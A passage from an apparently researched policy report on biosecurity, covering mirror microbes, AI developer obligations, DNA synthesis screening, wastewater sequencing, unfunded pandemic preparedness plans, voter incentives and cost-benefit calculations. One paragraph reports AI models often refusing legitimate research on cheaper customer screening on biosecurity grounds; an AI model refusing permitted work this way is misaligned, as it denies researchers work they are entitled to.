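The objections concern where research should stop. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fear of a distant organism should not halt useful work on molecules. Others doubt the threat, since scientists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary bacterium from nonliving parts. Some tools, such as a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, would help drug development but also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Banning the finished organism would hinder research very little, but banning the intermediate steps would hinder it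 more, and scientists have not agreed on which steps to include.

Governments have left mirror microbes mostly to scientists and advisers. A bioethics committee at UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has recommended a non-binding precautionary moratorium. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror microbe made as a weapon, but not one made for research. American rules on gain-of-function research fit poorly because they were written for work that makes existing pathogens more dangerous. Governments could act now, while mirror microbes are still far off and few laboratories or companies would object. With synthetic DNA, that was no longer possible by the time officials took an interest.

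### Duties on AI developers

The EU's AI Act is one of two sets of rules in force that require AI developers to consider biological misuse. It obliges companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk among the four risks that signers must always examine. Most of the leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations in August 2026 and can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue.

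California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law sets no minimum safety standard for models. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

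These laws leave out smaller developers and most specialized biology models, which are trained on genetic or protein data and need far less computing power. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats the governance of general-purpose models, biological AI tools and biological data as three separate problems. Its appendix on American legislative proposals about biosecurity and AI runs to about fifteen pages, but Congress has not imposed a general duty on AI developers to prevent biological misuse. Britain has promised only to consider legislation.

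Safeguards in AI models also hinder science, because models can refuse legitimate work. Acelas and colleagues were studying how to make customer checks cheaper, but had to exclude four AI models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, because the models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Verified access for professionals would reduce the problem, but someone would have to check those users, much as DNA suppliers check their customers.

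### Why cheap measures took so long

For years DNA suppliers had commercial reasons not to screen orders. The Center for Health Security (2025) pointed out that voluntary rules favor companies that avoid the modest cost of screening. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that as the price of DNA fell and the number of orders rose, the checks took a growing share of each sale. Many suppliers had also promised to keep customers' sequences secret, so they were reluctant to share orders with an outside screening service.

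Technical disagreement added to the delay. Officials could not certify screening software without a standard test, and *Safety by design* noted in 2023 that no widely available benchmark existed. NIST has since developed benchmarks, which Mehta and Hopkins judge mature enough to support broader requirements. They think a mandate without such tests could have led to compliance only on paper. The lack of tests is a fair defense of caution before about 2024, but a much weaker defense of the later delay.

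Most of the recent delay is political, although hardly any politicians opposed gene synthesis screening. Biden's screening rule depended on an executive order on AI that the next president revoked, and its replacement depended on an order about gain-of-function research. New Zealand's version is part of a bill on genetically modified crops and animals, and Europe's is part of a large package of industrial policy. Governments rarely give a small precaution its own legislation, so its progress depends on the larger bill or order that contains it. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the American advocacy group ARI asked Congress to write the funding requirement into law to prevent "policy whiplash" between administrations. The White House also had few staff left to finish the work, and cuts at the health department stalled related work there.

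Federal activity on screening has increased, but little of it amounts to adoption. Mehta and Hopkins count 3 federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022. Five of the 18 were bills, none of which has become law, two were letters from members of Congress, and most of the rest were strategies, reports and announcements. Only the 2024 framework set a purchasing rule for laboratories, and the next administration ordered its replacement within days of the date it was due to take effect.

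The wider gap will still be open three years after that framework. The bills now before Congress expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined bill early in its term and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. On that optimistic schedule, the first American rules covering every supplier would appear in 2028, twenty-two years after the government's own advisers pointed out the problem.

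## Major investments proposed, and why most were not funded

Rules and small programs are not enough to detect a new pathogen in sewage or vaccinate a country against it, which costs billions of dollars. Since 2021 a bipartisan commission, the Biden White House and a group of biologists have each proposed funding this work, at up to about $18 billion a year. Congress adopted none of the packages. The most likely reason is that politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster, so preparedness tends to lose out to other items in the same bill. The plans also had flaws that gave legislators reason to hesitate.

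### Detecting a pathogen nobody is looking for

Most laboratory tests detect only the microbe they were designed for. A hospital that gives a flu test to a patient with a new virus gets a negative result and does not identify the virus. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading fragments of all the DNA and RNA in a sample, whatever organism they came from.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium's *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021), co-written by Kevin Esvelt, proposed doing this continuously with sewage and river water. Software would cut the readings into strings of 30 to 40 genetic letters and count how often each occurred. Counts for strings from ordinary gut bacteria would stay roughly level, while counts for those from a spreading virus would rise together exponentially. The software would join overlapping strings into longer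 sequences, from which scientists could identify the organism. Every site could then run a more sensitive test for it, and laboratories could check stored samples to find out when it arrived.

In 2013, Israeli monitors found poliovirus in wastewater from the town of Rahat, and a mass vaccination campaign ended the outbreak before any child was paralyzed. An unknown virus is harder to detect this way because the signal is faint and nobody knows which part of the data to watch.

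The Observatory is now part of SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tests AI models. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes how its researchers estimate the amount of sequencing a network needs. They work out what share of the genetic fragments in sewage comes from a virus when 1 percent of the population has it. If that share were one in ten million (a round number for illustration), a sample of a billion fragments would contain about a hundred from the virus. If only 0.01 percent of people were infected, the sample would contain about one, too few to show a trend. Catching the outbreak that early would take roughly a hundred times as much sequencing, so the price of a network depends mostly on how early a government wants its warning.

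The consortium priced four versions for the United States:

| Places sampled | Sites | Setup, billions of dollars | Yearly cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports of entry | 328 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Ports and major river basins | 706 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus cities over 100,000 people and 450 airports | 1,470 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Ports, 2,264 watersheds, towns over 25,000 people and 900 airports | 5,013 | 18.4 | 10.4 |

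The largest version would need about 30,000 sequencing machines at $600,000 each, and running them would account for about four-fifths of its yearly cost. The consortium assumed that a run would cost $900, when a laboratory was paying about $4,000. Sequencing has become much cheaper since 2021, but the consortium had already included that drop in its estimate. It forecast that the network would detect any spreading biological threat within days or weeks, though nobody had run such a system.

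The existing network is much smaller than the full system would be. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites over two years. The full system would collect that many samples in about 35 minutes. Most of the money comes from private donors. The Nucleic Acid Observatory names Open Philanthropy, a foundation, as its main funder, and a federal science agency supports one of the partner laboratories.

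A much cheaper design would use samples the government already collects. Grimm, who worked at the Observatory, notes in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that the CDC swabs arriving travelers, tests airplane waste and monitors sewage from areas with more than 100 million people, but has funding to test only for specific pathogens. Grimm would spend $44 million a year sequencing nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports, $10 million on airplane waste at six airports, and $26 million on patient samples that were negative on all other tests. Data storage and better software would bring the total to as much as $100 million, about 1 percent of the running cost of the largest network.

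Grimm's simulations suggest that the swabs would reveal a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015 percent of air travelers. The same share of the American population would be about 50,000 people. Detection at that point would be late for containing the virus, but far earlier than hospitals would notice something odd.

### Vaccines, masks and cleaner air

Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence because almost twenty years of research on coronaviruses had taught them which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Most of the other 25 virus families that infect people are less well understood. The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) therefore proposed choosing at least one representative virus from each family and doing the same work on it in advance, through animal studies and small human trials.

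When a new virus in the family appeared, manufacturers would insert its genetic instructions into a vaccine design they already knew how to make. The White House hoped this would meet the 100-day vaccine target, which the 2022 biodefense strategy kept. The record, set with COVID-19, was 314 days. The White House also wanted factories to make ordinary vaccines between pandemics, since an idle plant cannot restart quickly. The program would cover only viruses. Small trials can show that a vaccine provokes an immune response without proving that it prevents disease, so some large-scale testing would still have to wait for an outbreak.

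Masks and cleaner air matter most in the months before a vaccine is ready, and neither depends on knowing what the pathogen is. A well-fitting respirator filters out small particles whatever microbe they carry. In early 2020 the U.S. national stockpile held about 12 million usable N95 respirators, while officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion in one year of a severe pandemic. Reusable respirators last for years and would avoid the need to store billions of disposable ones. Roughly 50 million Americans work in health care, food, power, water and other essential jobs, depending on who is counted. Equipping all of them would cost $2.5 billion, assuming $50 each with spare filters. The respirators would protect only people who had been fitted for them and wore them properly, and only against airborne infection.

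Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps reduce the amount of live virus in a room. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, its concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to how fast the air is cleaned, so going from two complete air changes an hour to six cuts it by about two-thirds, ignoring other losses. People at close range would still be exposed. Cleaner air would also reduce colds and influenza every winter, making it one of the few pandemic defenses that are useful in ordinary years. The drawback is the amount of space to cover. American commercial buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor, and the White House wanted $3.1 billion for protective equipment and indoor air together, which would have come to about three cents a square foot even if all of it had gone to buildings.

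### What Operation Warp Speed bought

Operation Warp Speed, which the first Trump administration launched in May 2020 to develop COVID-19 vaccines, is the best evidence that large sums can produce results. The government backed six candidates using three technologies. It also ordered hundreds of millions of doses and helped pay for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Companies normally wait for trial results before building production lines, because most candidates fail. The government took on that financial risk so that manufacturing and testing could happen at the same time.

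Operation Warp Speed had committed about $18 billion by the end of 2020. Regulators authorized two of its six vaccine candidates that December and two more later, but the other two were never authorized in the United States. The program missed its delivery targets. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people in December, but about 3 million received a first dose. By the end of that month, more than 300,000 Americans had died of COVID-19.

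In 2022 the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, published an estimate that Covid-19 vaccines had prevented more than 3 million American deaths by that November. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved without a vaccine, and others are far lower. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the vaccines had saved about 2.5 million lives worldwide. Federal spending on mRNA vaccines, the main type used, reached about $32 billion, including later purchases. Even if the true American figure were a tenth of the Commonwealth Fund's, the cost would be about $100,000 per death prevented.

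Congress funded Operation Warp Speed with emergency money while COVID-19 was killing people in every state. Under the later proposals, Congress would have provided similar sums before anyone had fallen ill.

### What the proposals asked for

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published the Apollo Program for Biodefense in January 2021. The commission proposed spending about $10 billion a year for ten years on fifteen technology priorities, including prototype vaccines, drugs that work against many viruses, routine sequencing, better masks and safer buildings. The stated aim was to end the era of pandemics by 2030.

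The White House borrowed the comparison that September for its own plan, which would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, on top of existing budgets:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Vaccines | 24.2 |
| Drugs and other treatments | 11.8 |
| American public health system | 6.5 |
| Diagnostic tests | 5.0 |
| Early warning | 3.1 |
| Protective equipment and indoor air | 3.1 |
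| Preparedness in other countries | 2.8 |
| Tracking an outbreak under way | 2.3 |
| Stockpiles and supply chains | 2.1 |
| Laboratory safety and prevention of biological attacks | 2.0 |
| Regulation and clinical trial networks | 1.6 |
| Management | 0.8 |

Vaccines, treatments and tests took 63 percent of the money. Prevention took 3 percent, about its share of the regular budget. The early warning line came to between $310 million and $440 million a year, about the cost of the consortium's smallest network, and it also had to pay for sequencing samples from hospital patients and for a global warning system.

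In March 2022 Biden asked for more, this time $88.2 billion. According to the Office of Management and Budget, $81.7 billion of this was for the health department and $6.5 billion was for the State Department and foreign aid. Of the health department's share, $40 billion was for its preparedness office (ASPR), $28 billion for the CDC, $12.1 billion for NIH and $1.6 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. Shulman and Thornley say the money would have paid for advanced protective equipment and prototype vaccines, among other things. Spread over five years, the request was $17.6 billion a year, more than one and a half times the regular biodefense budget the president sought for 2023.

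Biden wanted this to be mandatory funding, which does not need a new vote each year. That would have made it steadier than most biodefense funding, but it would also have taken annual control of the money away from the congressional committees that write the budget.

### What Congress passed and what later administrations cut

According to Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal*, the administration hoped to start the 2021 plan with $15 billion from a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Senate was evenly divided, so the Democrats needed all their own votes. The version the House passed that November included about $10 billion for public health and preparedness combined. The bill failed when Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, refused to support it. The smaller law that replaced it in August 2022, the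 Inflation Reduction Act, contained money for climate and health insurance but none for pandemics.

Congress did not fund the $88.2 billion request either. The month it came out, congressional leaders dropped $15.6 billion for the COVID-19 response from a spending bill, partly because members objected to taking some of it from money promised to the states. Congress was unlikely to pay for preparing for future pandemics when it could not agree on funding the response to the existing one. Biden asked for $20 billion in each of the next two years, and Congress again did not provide it.

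Some parts of the 2021 plan got money by other routes. The emergency relief law of March 2021 had already provided $1.75 billion for sequencing virus samples, and the CDC used about $200 million of emergency money to set up a center for forecasting outbreaks. In 2023 the administration put $5 billion of leftover COVID-19 money into Project NextGen, which supported better coronavirus vaccines and treatments. The debt-limit deal that June took back about $27 billion of other unspent pandemic funds. The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness Plan Annual Report* (2022) describes agencies making progress on the plan, but they were relying on existing budgets and on emergency funds that were running out.

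The second Trump administration cancelled much of what remained. In March 2025 the health department moved to end $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly to state and local health agencies, though a judge blocked the cuts in states that sued. NIH ended a network of nine centers that were developing antiviral drugs for virus families with pandemic potential. In May the department cancelled $766 million in awards to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. In August it wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Manufacturers can quickly swap the genetic instructions in mRNA vaccines, and the 100-day target depended heavily on this kind of technology. Kennedy, the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that other technologies were safer. That spring the administration had announced $500 million for one of those technologies,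 an older method that uses whole inactivated viruses.

The 2026 record is more mixed. The American Society for Microbiology welcomed the first increase since 2023 for the CDC's pathogen-sequencing program. The CDC's 2027 budget request supports Biothreat Radar, a system that includes metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry, which is close to Grimm's idea. R&D World reports that a House committee approved money for it, in a bill that passed 34 to 28 on party lines and cut other health programs. But the CDC's sewage monitoring depended heavily on pandemic money, which is running out, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*. Senators Tim Scott, a Republican, and Cory Booker, a Democrat, introduced a bill in March to expand the monitoring. Lawmakers also criticized the agreement to move NIH research money to military biodefense, according to CIDRAP's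 *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*. No large package is before Congress, although CIDRAP reports that the health agencies told it in July that they needed far more money for countermeasures.

### Whether voters are to blame

Politicians may neglect preparedness because it wins no votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this for floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters. The study compared federal spending in each American county with the vote for the incumbent president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year, to measure whether the president's party gained support in a county when spending there rose by more than elsewhere.

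Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of around $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Over roughly the same years, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

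The same data suggest that voters were rewarding the wrong kind of spending. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle, or a little over $7 per dollar spent. The estimate rose to about $15 when they included benefits in later years, discounted for interest and for wear on flood walls and equipment. This is an average, and the next project may return less than those already built.

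Healy and Malhotra also found that voters ignored preparedness even when a project began and ended within one presidential term, so a successor getting the credit does not fully explain the pattern. Voters responded to who received the money, rewarding direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops, but not relief that paid for shared goods, such as clearing debris. Nearly everything in the pandemic plans was a shared good. During COVID-19 the government sent households about $800 billion in direct payments, more than forty times what it had committed to Warp Speed by the end of 2020.

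Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not care about disaster prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention, even for pandemics. Respondents then rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

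Because it is easy to support sensible things in a survey, Gilens and colleagues also examined real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the eleven disaster-prevention measures (82 percent) that state legislatures put on general election ballots, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. Eleven measures are too few to show that prevention is more popular than other causes, but the results cast doubt on the claim that voters oppose it. Neither the surveys nor the votes show support for a particular pandemic program, and support for spending more on prevention fell somewhat between the two surveys.

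The two studies conflict less than the researchers' disagreement suggests. Healy and Malhotra measured what voters reward, while Gilens and colleagues used a survey to measure what people want when they are told exactly what the governor has done. In a real election, few people know that their county received a flood-control grant, and fewer still would know that a laboratory had finished a prototype vaccine. Officials may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators overestimated how much voters cared about relief.

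For pandemics, this explanation rests on an analogy, since no county-level record exists of votes won or lost over virus research. But it fits what happened in 2021. Preparedness had no organized opponents among Democrats, but it was a small part of a bill full of benefits that voters would notice, such as monthly payments to parents. Negotiators cut it before the bill failed, and the smaller law that followed did not include it.

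### Panic and neglect, shared benefits, lobbying and distrust

American biodefense spending rose quickly after 2001 and then leveled off, which matches the first half of the familiar cycle in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and forget afterwards. The timing in 2021 fits that cycle less well, because neglect of the next pandemic began during the current one. When the White House published its plan that September, COVID-19 was killing close to 2,000 Americans a day. An emergency draws attention to pandemics, but it also uses up the money, staff and patience that long-term plans need.

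A country that detects a virus early or designs a vaccine also helps countries that paid nothing, so each has a reason to wait for others to act. This explains much of the shortfall in the Pandemic Fund and much of why smaller countries invest so little. It explains much less about the United States, where COVID-19 cost an estimated $16 trillion, enough to make the defenses worth considering for domestic reasons alone. The foreign component was also only 4 percent of the 2021 plan and 7 percent of the 2022 request, and Congress could have cut it and kept the rest.

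Lobbying has shaped what the government buys. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the national stockpile's annual budget had gone to anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. Companies with a product to sell have a strong reason to lobby for it, but a vaccine against an unknown virus has no manufacturer yet. That helps explain why the budget favors old threats over new ones, but not why the total stayed low, since drug companies would have received much of the proposed $24.2 billion for vaccines and had good reason to support it.

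Distrust explains the cancellations better than it explains the original refusal to fund. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, with a much steeper drop among Republicans. Arguments about school closures, vaccine mandates and the origin of the virus made "pandemic preparedness" sound to many people like a plan to repeat policies they had resented. Kennedy's decision on mRNA vaccines is part of that history. But the reconciliation bill needed no Republican votes, and Democrats dropped the funding even though their voters still mostly trusted the health agencies.

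### Whether legislators judged the plans to be poor value

Congress may have decided that the proposals were not worth the price, and there were reasonable grounds for thinking so. The 2021 plan gave one sum for each goal, labeled preliminary, and no costs for individual projects. It called for a single office with power to move money between projects, but that office did not exist, and nobody in the government had comparable authority over biodefense. The 2022 request would have given $28 billion to the CDC, whose first COVID-19 test kits had failed.

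Legislators could also fairly object that the White House's estimate of pandemic losses was too high. It assumed that a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 would strike every 20 years, for an average loss of $800 billion a year. If one struck every 100 years, the average loss would be $160 billion a year. The plans may pass a cost-benefit test at either rate.

By 2022 Congress had already provided trillions of dollars for COVID-19, and three dozen Republican senators demanded a full account of how agencies had spent it before they would consider more. Inflation was also the highest in forty years. Asking for another $88 billion therefore looked careless, even to people who agreed that the risk was serious.

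But Congress does not seem to have carefully judged whether the plans were worth funding. It never held a separate vote on either one, and almost everything in them went unfunded when the larger bill failed. A committee that thought the packages overpriced could have kept the best parts, such as the $3.1 billion for early warning or the stockpile of respirators, and dropped the rest. Legislators who doubted the agencies' competence could have funded the missing management office, which at $0.8 billion was the cheapest line in the plan.

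The progress of Biothreat Radar gives the value argument some support. It costs a small fraction of the earlier plans, has an agency in charge and would operate in familiar places such as airports. The administration and a House committee have both backed it while cutting other health spending. That suggests legislators will pay for a specific, modest defense that they can describe to voters as protecting the border. Prototype vaccines for 26 virus families are harder to explain in those terms, and nobody has yet found a way to win funding for them in a year without a pandemic.

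## Cost-benefit arguments for doing more

Congress never formally compared the costs and benefits of the large biodefense plans, but several researchers have. By their methods, a cheap precaution is worth having on almost any estimate of the risk. A $300 billion package of biological defenses is well worth the cost if Toby Ord's estimate is right. On lower estimates it isn't worth the cost unless it also limits the damage from natural pandemics. The benefits of spare vaccine factories exceed their costs under every assumption their proponents tested.

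### The value of a statistical life

Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from how much money people would give up for a small reduction in their risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 workers would accept $700 less a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 lower chance of death each year. Together they give up $7 million a year, and on average one fewer of them dies each year, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies mostly rely on wage comparisons, while European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay.

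The value of a statistical life rises with prices and incomes. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) used $11.8 million for 2021, and the department uses $14.2 million for 2025. Shulman and Thornley start from $7 million, the bottom of the department's 2021 range, to avoid the charge of inflating the benefits.

Cost-benefit analysis can work even for a disaster that kills billions, because a government program changes each person's odds of dying only slightly. No sum would persuade most people to accept certain death, but the program that Shulman and Thornley assess would lower each American's chance of dying by about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is smaller than the changes economists usually study.

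### Discounting

Money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere, and people prefer benefits sooner, so economists shrink future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay:

present value = future benefit ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

At a discount rate of 7 percent, a benefit of $100 in ten years is worth $51 today. At 3 percent it is worth $74, and at 2 percent $82. For dangers that may be decades away, the choice of rate can determine whether the benefits of prevention exceed the costs.

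American guidance on the discount rate has changed with the presidency. From 2003, the White House budget office told agencies to assess regulations at both 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration lowered the rate to 2 percent in November 2023, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. In the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 guidance. Most of the nine experts who reviewed Biden's draft also thought the change to the rate ill-advised, one of them writes in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, so the dispute is not only partisan. OIRA, the office that reviews federal regulations, now uses 7 percent to compare the costs of new rules with the savings from repealed ones, according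 to its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

A much lower official discount rate, which OMB (2026) set in March at 1.6 percent above inflation for ten-year projects, does not apply here. Agencies may use it to find the cheapest way to reach a goal the government has already chosen, but not to decide whether a public investment is worth making.

Agencies have to weigh costs and benefits before they issue major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that ignored the results. For spending, the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* recommends cost-benefit analysis of federal programs, but Congress can fund or refuse a program without one. A favorable analysis therefore strengthens the case for a biodefense plan but does not legally entitle it to funding.

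### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the United States should pay for a ten-year package against three dangers: engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher bar than the thresholds in most pandemic forecasts. These are the costs:

| Part of the package | Ten-year cost, billions of dollars |
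|---|---|
| Biden's five-year biodefense request of 2022, funded twice | 176.4 |
| The largest version of the sewage-sequencing network | 122.4 |
| A Biological Weapons Convention office with $80 million a year | 0.8 |
| Measures against nuclear war | 10 |
| AI safety and governance | 10 |
| Total | 319.6 |

To be cautious, they treat the package as costing $400 billion. The benefits follow in five steps:

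1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. The world's population stays below 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
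5. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7 percent reduces it to $646 billion.

Spending about $1,200 per person now would reduce each person's risk by an amount worth nearly $2,000, or about 1.6 times the cost.

Several of these choices make the package look less worthwhile. The fifth step halves the benefit because Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole bill on the first day, although most of the costs would fall year by year. If costs and benefits arrived together, the benefits would be more than three times the cost. Shulman and Thornley think the package would actually lower the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

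Shulman and Thornley also run a harsher test, which values the package by the years of healthy life it adds, as health economists often do with treatments. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American medical researchers often cite, it is worth about $206 billion, less than the package costs. They object that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and has no principled basis.

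The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk assumed in the first step is the weakest part of the argument, because Shulman and Thornley do not model how any measure would prevent a catastrophe. Instead, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like this one in 2025 and judge whether the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On Ord's estimates, 18 or 19 of every thousand would otherwise suffer one during the decade, so the package would have to remove only about 5 percent of the risk.

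But the biological measures need their own cost-benefit test, because the whole package would pass if the AI measures alone delivered the 0.1-point reduction in risk, even if the biological spending achieved nothing. On Ord's figures, AI accounts for 10 of the 18 percentage points of risk over the century (before allowing for overlap), and the AI measures cost $10 billion. Engineered pandemics account for 3 points, and the biological measures cost about $300 billion, or 94 percent of the itemized total.

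### The break-even point for the biological measures

A break-even calculation avoids having to guess how well a program works. It gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost, which readers can then judge for themselves:

break-even reduction = cost × (1 + discount rate)^years ÷ (value of a statistical life × American deaths in the event)

If the biological measures cost $300 billion, each life saved is valued at $7 million, and a pandemic would kill 183 million Americans, the measures would have to cut the risk by about 0.046 percentage points over the decade to justify their cost, with benefits discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years. Ord's estimate of 3 percent a century is roughly 0.30 points a decade, so the measures would have to remove about 15 percent of the risk. Ord was estimating only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers. The chance of an engineered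 pandemic that kills 5 billion people must be at least as high, so by Ord's estimate the measures would need to remove at most 15 percent of that risk.

The package is no longer worth its cost if the assumed catastrophe is smaller. The range that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament includes a 1 percent chance by 2100 of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 0.13 percentage points a decade. A tenth of the American population is 33 million people, so the expected toll over ten years is about 42,500 American deaths. At $7 million per death, discounted as before, eliminating the entire risk would be worth only about $150 billion, half the cost of the package.

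The next table gives the share of the risk that the $300 billion would have to remove under different forecasts. The cautious column values a life at $7 million and uses a 7 percent discount rate, and the standard column uses $11.8 million and 3 percent. Both assume that the costs come first and the benefits last.

| Forecast for engineered pandemics | Expected American deaths in ten years | Cautious | Standard |
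|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, with 5 billion deaths worldwide | about 557,000 | 15% | 6% |
| Tournament's biorisk experts, 1 and 10 percent thresholds | about 160,000 | 53% | 21% |
| Superforecasters, 1 and 10 percent thresholds | about 49,000 | Cannot break even | 70% |
| 1 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity | about 42,500 | Cannot break even | 80% |

Ord's row differs from the last one mainly because the assumed pandemic is more than five times as deadly. Ord's 3 percent is a personal judgement, so spending $300 billion based on that row alone would be rash. At standard values, there is a respectable case for the package using the experts' row. Using the superforecasters' row, the package would be worth its cost only if it prevented most of the expected deaths, which no vaccine program or warning network could be guaranteed to do.

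Testing the package as a whole also hides differences between its parts, because each measure against a danger makes the others less valuable. In an example with invented numbers, Shulman and Thornley assume a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak ends in an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratory research would halve the first probability, and a sewage-sequencing network would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but if the government has already adopted one, the other removes only 0.25.

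They use the example to argue that extra spending brings steeply diminishing returns, and the same is true within their own package. The largest network would cost $122 billion over a decade, and on Ord's estimate it would break even by removing about 6 percent of the risk. If cheaper measures had already halved the risk, it would have to remove about 12 percent of the remainder. The relevant alternative is Grimm's airport-based design, which would cost at most $100 million a year, or $1 billion over a decade. Nobody has estimated how much more protection the largest network would provide for the extra $121 billion.

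### The case from ordinary pandemics

A footnote in Shulman and Thornley's chapter contains an argument that does not depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, by Cutler and Summers's estimate, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, or 1 percent a year. A program that lowered the yearly chance by 0.2 points, from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, would be worth:

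0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

The biological measures cost about $30 billion a year and narrowly pass a cost-benefit test. To justify that cost, they would have to remove almost a fifth of the risk. Reducing the damage from each pandemic by a fifth would be worth as much as preventing one in five. This makes the target easier to reach, because most of the money would go to vaccines, treatments and tests that work after an outbreak starts.

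Small changes to the $16 trillion loss estimate can reverse the result. Without the mental-health losses, the benefit falls to $29 billion, slightly less than the package costs. But more Americans died than the 625,000 that Cutler and Summers projected. Valuing the additional deaths at $7 million each adds about $4 trillion to the loss, which raises the benefit to about $37 billion even without the mental-health losses. A faster economic recovery than they expected reduces the loss, and so the benefit.

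Shulman and Thornley say a reduction of one fifth "seems easily achievable," but they do not estimate it. The closest supporting figure is a World Bank estimate, cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. That program differs from the American package and would cost about a tenth as much per year. The estimate is some evidence that a reduction of one fifth is possible, and stronger evidence that it could be achieved for less than the American package would cost.

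This argument makes the case for large spending much less speculative, but a government that accepted it would buy general vaccines and surveillance and would have no particular reason to prevent the misuse of biology.

### A precaution that costs $50 million a year

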